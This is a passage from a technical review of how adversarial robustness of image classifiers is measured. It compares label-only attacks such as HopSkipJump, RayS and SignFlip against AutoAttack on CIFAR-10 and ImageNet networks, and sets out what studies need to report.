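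Rounding to 32 bits also cannot explain Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. HopSkipJump reached only 53.5% on their standard ResNet-18 with 4,000 queries and ε = 0.05, whereas in the original HopSkipJump paper about 70% of images fell within the tighter limit of 8/255 after 1,000 queries. A coarser number format, such as whole colour levels, would erase the probes on CIFAR-10 too, but Liu and colleagues do not state which format they used.

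Two independent experiments suggest that HopSkipJump can work on ImageNet. In the tests by Garcia, Chen and colleagues, its ℓ∞ version scored 0.832 on a standard network, on a scale where RayS scores 1. An attack that stalled at 20% could not come so close to RayS, which succeeds on nearly every image. Rahmati and colleagues' ℓ2 medians on ResNet-50 also kept falling as the query budget grew, although they were 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as the original medians. Two working versions of an attack can perhaps be expected to differ by that much.

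The published settings are not enough to determine why the figures differ. Chen and Gu may have used the same faulty implementation as Liu and colleagues, or the two groups may have made different mistakes that led to similar figures. The original 100 images may also have been unusual. Finding out would require running the different implementations on the same images.

The discrepancy between studies affects how much adversarial training appears to help. In the 2026 comparison, HopSkipJump's success rate at 1,000 queries was 20.5% on the standard ImageNet network and 10.5% on the robust one, a difference of 10 percentage points. The original study's median perturbation of 0.057 at that budget implies a success rate somewhat below 50% on the standard network. If the robust network's rate stayed at 10.5%, the difference could be 30 points or more, but a working attack might also do better on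 the robust network.

### Sixteen networks under the same attacks

Dong and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running every attack on a shared platform, with the same attack settings for all defences. Their 2019 benchmark covers eight CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet networks. Its two hard-label attacks, Boundary Attack and Evolutionary, both search along the decision boundary, but Evolutionary uses an evolution strategy to choose its moves. Both minimise ℓ2 distance and start from an image of random colour values.

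The curves of accuracy against queries use an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, twice the RobustBench limit. Dong and colleagues report that the defences behave much as they do under score-based attacks. Adversarially trained networks are the most robust overall, and their robustness carries over from the ℓ∞ perturbations used in training to ℓ2 ones.

Dong and colleagues give exact figures for the score-based results, which show the pattern. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, with up to 20,000 queries for NES and 𝒩Attack. RSE (random self-ensemble) is a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions.

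| Network | Clean | BIM (white-box) | NES (class scores) | 𝒩Attack (class scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

The ranking of two defences can change with the strength of the attack and with ε. Adversarial training is 2.4 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images, but 1.2 points less accurate under NES and 8.5 points less accurate under BIM. Under white-box attacks, Dong and colleagues found TRADES ahead at ε = 0.05 but behind at 0.15. TRADES is also behind on clean images, where ε = 0, so the two accuracy curves must cross at least twice.

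Similar crossings occur as the query budget grows. Before the first query, the accuracy of each network is its clean accuracy, so the standard network leads the adversarially trained one by 5.3 points. With s for the attack success rate on each network, it stays ahead as long as

$$92.6\,(1-s_{\text{std}}) > 87.3\,(1-s_{\text{adv}})$$

The robust network overtakes the standard one in accuracy once the attack has broken 5.7% of the images on the standard network, provided it has broken none on the robust one. An efficient attack reaches this point within a few dozen queries, while a slow one may need thousands. A study that stops earlier will rank the standard network first, even though that network's accuracy eventually falls to zero.

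Dong and colleagues therefore recommend publishing whole curves. This is especially important for hard-label attacks, because researchers choose the query budget partly by how many queries they have the resources to run.

### Why randomised defences look strong

RSE has less than half the accuracy of the adversarially trained network under BIM, but its accuracy is 14 points higher under NES. RSE's median perturbation is 0.018 under BIM and 0.293 under NES, about 16 times as large. For the adversarially trained network, the NES median is only 1.6 times the BIM median. Dong and colleagues found that RSE also resists the two hard-label attacks better than the other defences.

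The ImageNet results are similar. The R&P defence randomly resizes and pads each image before passing it to an Inception v3 network. Its clean accuracy is 77.0%, one point below the standard Inception v3. An adversarially trained network called FD was the most robust under white-box attacks, but R&P and another randomised defence had higher accuracy than FD and the other networks in most cases under score-based and hard-label attacks. Randomising the input to an ordinary network can therefore make it seem as robust as an adversarially trained one, or more robust.

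Random labels interfere with HopSkipJump partly through its binary search, which never rechecks an earlier answer. If each label is wrong with probability 5%, all 24 answers in an ℓ∞ search on CIFAR-10 are correct only 0.95²⁴ ≈ 29% of the time. A wrong answer can leave the image too far from the decision boundary for the probes to be useful, or lead the attacker to accept an image that the network usually classifies correctly.

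The second problem is that the probes are much smaller than the noise. Suppose the defence adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and the boundary is flat. The noise then moves the image toward or away from the boundary by a random distance with standard deviation σ. A probe of length δ moves it by about s = δ/√d. Each label depends on the sum of the two movements, and the average amount of information about the boundary's direction falls to a fraction

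$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

of what it would be without noise.

In a CIFAR-10 attack with a current ℓ2 perturbation of 1.0 and noise of σ = 0.01 (about 2.5 colour levels), HopSkipJump's probes have s ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the fraction is about 1/1,700. The attacker would need 1,700², or nearly three million, times as many probes to get an equally good estimate.

Yet this noise hardly makes the network more robust. The network is wrong half the time at the original boundary and 98% of the time 0.02 beyond it. An attacker who knows where the boundary is needs a perturbation of 1.02 instead of 1.0 to fool the network almost every time.

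Longer probes remedy this. With s = σ, the fraction rises to 71%, and doubling the number of probes makes up for the loss. But in this example, each probe would be about 0.55 long, more than half the distance to the original image, so a curved boundary could make the estimate less accurate.

HopSkipJump became unstable when Chen and colleagues ran it against region-based classification, a defence that labels many random points around an image and takes a majority vote. They therefore stopped the binary search earlier, at a threshold of 0.01. In their derivation, the probe length is proportional to this threshold, so the change would also lengthen the probes if their code follows the derivation. With 2,000 queries on MNIST, the attack then succeeded on 82% of images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and on 93% at an ℓ2 limit of 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it matched a white-box attack designed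 for such defences.

The figures for 𝒩Attack in the table also suggest this. NES uses small probes, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per colour value, while 𝒩Attack samples much more widely. Under 𝒩Attack, RSE's accuracy fell to 48.6%, the same as the adversarially trained network's. That is still 25 points higher than under BIM, for which Dong and colleagues averaged the gradient over the noise.

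Defences that round the image can cause similar trouble without any randomness. Dong and colleagues found that JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels sometimes gave much higher accuracy under score-based and hard-label attacks. One likely reason is that rounding erases small probes, as 32-bit storage may do on ImageNet. Saving an image to an ordinary file also erases them, because the file stores only whole colour levels, which are 0.004 apart. A laboratory attack that relies on changes of 10⁻⁷ may therefore fail against a service that accepts only such files.

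### What a study needs to report

*Contract And Conquer* (2026) shows why settings matter. Its appendix lists a budget of 500 queries for most experiments, with 100 probes for HopSkipJump's gradient estimate and a maximum of 100 iterations. If the number of probes grows each round, as in the original attack, 500 queries allow only two or three moves, which a reader could not learn from the success rate alone.

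For hard-label figures to be comparable, a study needs to give:

- the implementation and its version, the norm that the attack minimises, and any setting that differs from the default, including the number and length of the probes and the threshold of the binary search;
- the number format of the images, and whether the attacker's images are rounded to whole colour levels;
- the exact network weights, the clean accuracy, and how the researchers chose the test images, including whether they used the same ones for every attack and budget;
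- which queries count toward the budget, when the attack stops, and whether the result is the last image or the best one found;
- the smallest perturbation for each image at several budgets, with failed attacks included;
- for a randomised network, how many times the researchers resubmitted each adversarial image and what share of wrong labels they counted as a success.

Studies that share code have fewer settings that can differ. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements 29 query-based attacks in a single codebase and tests them on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. But a mistake in shared code would affect every study that uses it, so researchers should still compare an attack's results on a standard network with published results before trying it on a robust network.

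Researchers using HopSkipJump can record the labels that its probes receive. Near a flat boundary with no noise, about half of these labels should be wrong. If all the labels are the same, a low success rate is weak evidence about the network.

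## How far label-only figures sit above AutoAttack

Estimating how many adversarial images a working attack has missed requires a stronger attack on the same network for comparison, usually AutoAttack if the network is robust. Checking the labels of an attack's probes can reveal that the attack has stalled, but it can't provide this estimate.

### Four attacks in place of PGD

PGD was the usual reference attack before 2020. Croce and Hein trace its failures mainly to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step, the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so a run of 1,000 iterations may be barely stronger than one of 50.

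Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically. The attack starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of the 100 iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

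AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once;
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn (all of them on CIFAR-10, the nine highest-scoring ones on ImageNet);
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image by the full ε and keeps a change if the class scores move closer to an error, with up to 5,000 queries.

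Each of AutoAttack's four attacks does badly on some network. In the worst case for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 89 percentage points higher than under the best of the four. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and just under 12 for the targeted DLR attack. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four breaks it, so only one of them has to work well on a given network.

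Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published deterministic networks. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The exception was a network whose designers had used PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure. Because AutoAttack needs no tuning, its results are also comparable across papers, which was seldom true of PGD.

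On ordinary adversarially trained networks, running all four of AutoAttack's attacks lowers robust accuracy only slightly more than running the best one alone. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy is 44.28% under the best single attack and 44.04% under all four.

### Matching the networks

On the original adversarially trained network, RayS lowers accuracy from 87.1% to 50.7%, which is 6.7 points above AutoAttack's 44.04%. The 54.0% that Chen and Gu's paper reports for "adversarial training" would make the gap 10 points, but it belongs to a retrained network with 87.4% clean accuracy. Their online leaderboard lists both networks, and their code loads them from separate files.

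No AutoAttack figure is available for the retrained network, but one can be estimated from its accuracy under PGD. Robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack on the original network, and 3.2 points higher on TRADES. If the difference is similar for the retrained network, its 50.6% under PGD implies about 47.5% under AutoAttack.

The comparison is easier for TRADES. Chen and Gu used ε = 0.031, as did Croce and Hein, who measured 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Chen and Gu measured 85.4% clean accuracy on 1,000 images, so the difference in clean accuracy is consistent with sampling error on the same network.

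The next table shows the gap between each attack and AutoAttack on these two networks, using Chen and Gu's results with up to 40,000 queries. Each share is the attack's success rate divided by AutoAttack's. The shares compare only how many images each attack broke, and the two attacks may have broken different images.

| Attack | TRADES, points above AutoAttack | TRADES, share of AutoAttack's successes | Retrained network, points above (estimate) | Retrained network, share (estimate) |
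|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 30.9 | 4% | 38 | 6% |
| HopSkipJump | 18.5 | 43% | 29 | 27% |
| RayS | 4.2 | 88% | 6.5 | 84% |
| Square Attack | 3.0 | 92% | 5 | 87% |

With 1,000 images, each gap has a margin of error of up to about 3 points. That hardly matters for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, but the RayS gap on TRADES could be from 1 to 7 points.

### RayS on nine other networks

Chen and Gu's leaderboard allows a more precise comparison for RayS. It covers 16 networks, and for nine of them the clean accuracy matches RobustBench to within rounding, as expected if both teams tested the same network on all 10,000 images. The table shows the six of these nine for which Croce and Hein also give a separate Square Attack figure. RST, UAT++ and Pretraining used extra training data.

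| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | RayS, 40,000 queries | RayS minus AutoAttack | Share of AutoAttack's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 89.69% | 59.53% | 66.63% | 64.6% | 5.1 | 83% |
| UAT++ | 86.46% | 56.03% | 66.37% | 62.1% | 6.1 | 80% |
| Pretraining | 87.11% | 54.92% | 61.99% | 60.1% | 5.2 | 84% |
| Robust overfitting | 85.34% | 53.42% | 61.37% | 58.6% | 5.2 | 84% |
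| Adversarial training, original | 87.14% | 44.04% | 53.10% | 50.7% | 6.7 | 85% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 41.44% | 55.53% | 47.7% | 6.3 | 85% |

The gaps for the other three models are 5.0 points (HYDRA), 5.9 points (MART) and 4.0 points (Backward Smoothing). Across all nine models, robust accuracy is on average 5.5 points higher under RayS than under AutoAttack, and RayS breaks 80% to 88% as many images as AutoAttack does.

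A small part of this gap comes from the different perturbation limits. RayS used 0.031 and AutoAttack used 8/255, which is larger by about a tenth of a colour level. On the original adversarially trained network, AutoAttack breaks an average of 5.4% of the test images per colour level, so the mismatch accounts for roughly half a percentage point.

Because the gap is so steady, RayS ranks the nine networks in almost the same order as AutoAttack. The order differs only among HYDRA, MART and UAT++, which are within 0.1 points of one another with RayS and within about 1 point with AutoAttack.

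Croce and colleagues remark that RayS tends to overestimate robustness even compared with the defences' original evaluations. This holds for 12 of the 16 networks on Chen and Gu's leaderboard. Three of the exceptions are defences whose white-box figures were already known to be far too high. The fourth is MART, whose reported accuracy is listed as 65.0%, compared with 62.2% under RayS and 56.29% under AutoAttack, so RayS revealed about a third of the overestimate.

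### The cost of losing gradients and scores

Square Attack uses class scores but no gradients, so its result helps separate the effect of losing gradients from that of losing scores. On TRADES, AutoAttack leaves 53.1% of images correctly classified, Square Attack 56.1%, and RayS, which uses only labels, 57.3%. Measured accuracy therefore rises by about 3 points when the attacker loses gradients and by another 1.2 when it also loses scores.

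About 14 points of HopSkipJump's 18.5-point gap on the same network reflect how it uses its queries under the ℓ∞ norm. A lack of information cannot explain most of the gap, since RayS also uses only labels. For Sign-OPT, which minimises ℓ2 distance, about 27 points reflect how it uses its queries.

How much of the gap comes from losing gradients and how much from losing scores depends on which score-based attack is used for comparison. On the retrained network, accuracy was 50.9% under SignHunter and 52.7% under Square Attack. Using SignHunter, losing gradients accounts for about 3.4 points of the gap and losing scores for 3.1. Using Square Attack, the figures are about 5.2 and 1.3.

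The query budget matters at least as much as access to scores. Square Attack gets only 5,000 queries in AutoAttack, and it leaves TRADES with 59.43% robust accuracy, 6.4 points above the figure for the full ensemble. On all six networks in the table above, RayS, which uses only labels, did better with 40,000 queries than Square Attack did with 5,000.

With unlimited queries, an attacker who sees only labels would be at no disadvantage. An image file has a finite number of possible values, so the attacker could in principle submit every permitted image and find every error. The gap between label-only and AutoAttack figures therefore depends on how much searching the attacker can do, and it should be wider on larger images with smaller query budgets.

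The gap can also disappear on an easier problem. For the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack gives 88.50% and HopSkipJump gives 87.58%.

### Thirteen attacks on ImageNet networks

Chen and Gu's leaderboard has no defences from after 2020. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) covers more recent networks, testing 13 attacks on ImageNet that have no access to the target's weights. Nine are transfer attacks, which build an adversarial image on another network, called a surrogate, and then try it on the target. Two more, BASES and TREMBA, combine surrogates with queries. The other two, Square Attack and SignFlip, use only queries. Square Attack uses the scores the target returns, while SignFlip uses only the labels.

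SignFlip maintains an image that the network misclassifies. In each round, it shrinks the perturbation slightly, then reverses the sign of a few entries, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Like RayS, it searches over signs, but it picks the entries at random instead of working through blocks.

Djilani and colleagues tested attacks on 5,000 images at ε = 4/255, the RobustBench limit for ImageNet, and gave Square Attack and SignFlip 1,000 queries each. They first compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Every attack except SignFlip and one transfer attack had a success rate above 40% on the standard network, while none exceeded 17% on the adversarially trained one.

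It is unclear how much Square Attack's success rate drops. Djilani and colleagues summarise the change as a fall from 79.04% to 16.06%, but elsewhere they give 79% as the success rate at ε = 16/255 with twice the queries.

They then tested nine robust networks from RobustBench. The table gives success rates on seven of them. The three ResNets had plain adversarial training, and the other four also had heavy data augmentation and large-scale pretraining.

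| Robust network | AutoAttack | Square Attack (scores) | SignFlip (labels) | SignFlip as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 10% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 6% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 5% |
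| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 6% |

SignFlip, the label-only attack used here, finds at most a tenth as many adversarial images as AutoAttack, while RayS finds more than four-fifths as many on CIFAR-10. SignFlip had one-fortieth of the query budget and attacked images with about 49 times as many pixel values, which may partly explain the difference. It may also be a weaker attack than RayS, since it did poorly on the standard network too.

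In this setting, the score-based Square Attack breaks about four to seven times as many images as the label-only SignFlip with the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10 with 40,000 queries, however, Square Attack and RayS, which also uses only labels, performed almost equally well.

The gap in percentage points can be misleading when networks differ this much in robustness. SignFlip's success rate is 40 points below AutoAttack's on the ResNet-50 and 24 points below it on Swin-L. The gap is smaller on Swin-L only because fewer images can be broken there. SignFlip finds a smaller share of those images than it does on the ResNet-50.

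Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack can serve as a proxy for robustness to attackers without white-box access. For label-only attacks, the table supports this when comparing the two groups of networks. SignFlip fools the ResNets on about 4% to 5% of images and the other networks on under 2%. But AutoAttack robustness does not usefully rank the four strongest networks by their robustness to SignFlip. Of these four, Swin-L has nearly the lowest attack success rate under AutoAttack and the highest under SignFlip, but the four SignFlip rates differ by less than 0.4 points, which could be chance.

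The main exception they found is an ensemble that mixes a robust network with a standard one. It ranks second under AutoAttack among the models they selected, yet several transfer attacks fool it more often than they fool plain adversarially trained networks. They attribute this to the surrogate models' similarity to the ensemble's standard network. They don't name SignFlip or Square Attack among the attacks that expose this weakness, so it may not extend to an attacker who relies on queries alone.

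Low success with 1,000 queries is reassuring for an operator who can enforce that limit, but it is much weaker evidence that the remaining images are safe, since AutoAttack fools the same networks on between a quarter and half of the images. Djilani and colleagues also doubled the budget for the query-only attacks, but 2,000 queries is still few for an image with 150,528 values. RayS needed around 10,000 iterations to level off on CIFAR-10.

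### How good AutoAttack is as a reference

AutoAttack's own figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and RobustBench records where a later attack has lowered them. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed 98 defended networks, 16 of which had a best known robust accuracy below AutoAttack's figure. For 11 of the 16, the reduction was at most 0.13 points.

The other five fell by between 0.4 and 11 points, and all have unusual designs. Two add a step that zeroes out small internal signals, one mixes several networks, one solves a differential equation, and one is the discontinuous k-winners-take-all defence. One of these five has the highest AutoAttack figure on the leaderboard, 75.28%, but the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack is now 73.10%. That puts it second to a network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. On the harder CIFAR-100, the first-ranked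 network on RobustBench reaches 42.67% under AutoAttack, and a later attack lowered that to 42.66%.

For TRADES and all nine networks in the RayS comparison, the label-only figure is at least as high as AutoAttack's. The gaps between the two figures could still be somewhat too small, but years of further attacks have not widened them.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack reports robustness at only one ε and cannot show how close it has come to the best possible attack. They replace it with ensembles of white-box attacks that look for the smallest perturbation of each image, as most hard-label attacks do. Let ρ_a(ε) be the robust accuracy under attack a, and let ρ_*(ε) be the robust accuracy when the smallest perturbation found by any attack in a large pool counts. They score attack a by comparing areas under these curves, up to the ε at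 which ρ_* reaches zero. Their formula is equivalent to

$$\frac{\int\left(\rho(0)-\rho_a(\varepsilon)\right)d\varepsilon}{\int\left(\rho(0)-\rho_*(\varepsilon)\right)d\varepsilon}$$

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy. This is the share used above for RayS, taken over all values of ε instead of one, with the pool in place of AutoAttack. A score of 1 means that the attack matches the best of the pool at every ε. It does not rule out a stronger attack outside the pool.

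Label-only attacks already provide the distances needed to compute the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. An image whose smallest perturbation has size d counts as robust at every ε below d, so it adds d to the area. Averaged over all images, the area is the mean boundary distance, which Chen and Gu report for each hard-label attack.

Scionis and colleagues tested their ensembles on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences. In the ℓ2 norm, an ensemble with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of them, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ensembles did so on 10 of the 13. The score covers the whole curve, so an ensemble can beat AutoAttack's score without finding a lower robust accuracy at 8/255. These results therefore do not show that AutoAttack's figures for the networks above are too high.

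The query budgets of gradient attacks are also not comparable to those of hard-label attacks. Scionis and colleagues count every forward or backward pass through the network as a query, so one gradient step uses two. A budget of 4,000 queries therefore allows 2,000 gradients, each with 3,072 numbers on CIFAR-10, or about six million numbers in total, whereas a hard-label attacker with the same budget gets only 4,000 labels.

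### Rankings at other limits

Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack's ranking of defences changes substantially once ε exceeds the RobustBench limit. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ norm.

The gap between a label-only attack and AutoAttack must also depend on ε. Under both attacks, accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and falls to zero once ε is large enough for both to break every image, so the gap is widest somewhere in between. The 5.5-point gap for RayS therefore applies to ε near 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

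The 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues used ε = 0.05 on ImageNet, more than three times the RobustBench limit of 4/255. At ε = 0.05, a label-only attack could rank defences differently from RobustBench even if it found an adversarial image whenever one existed.
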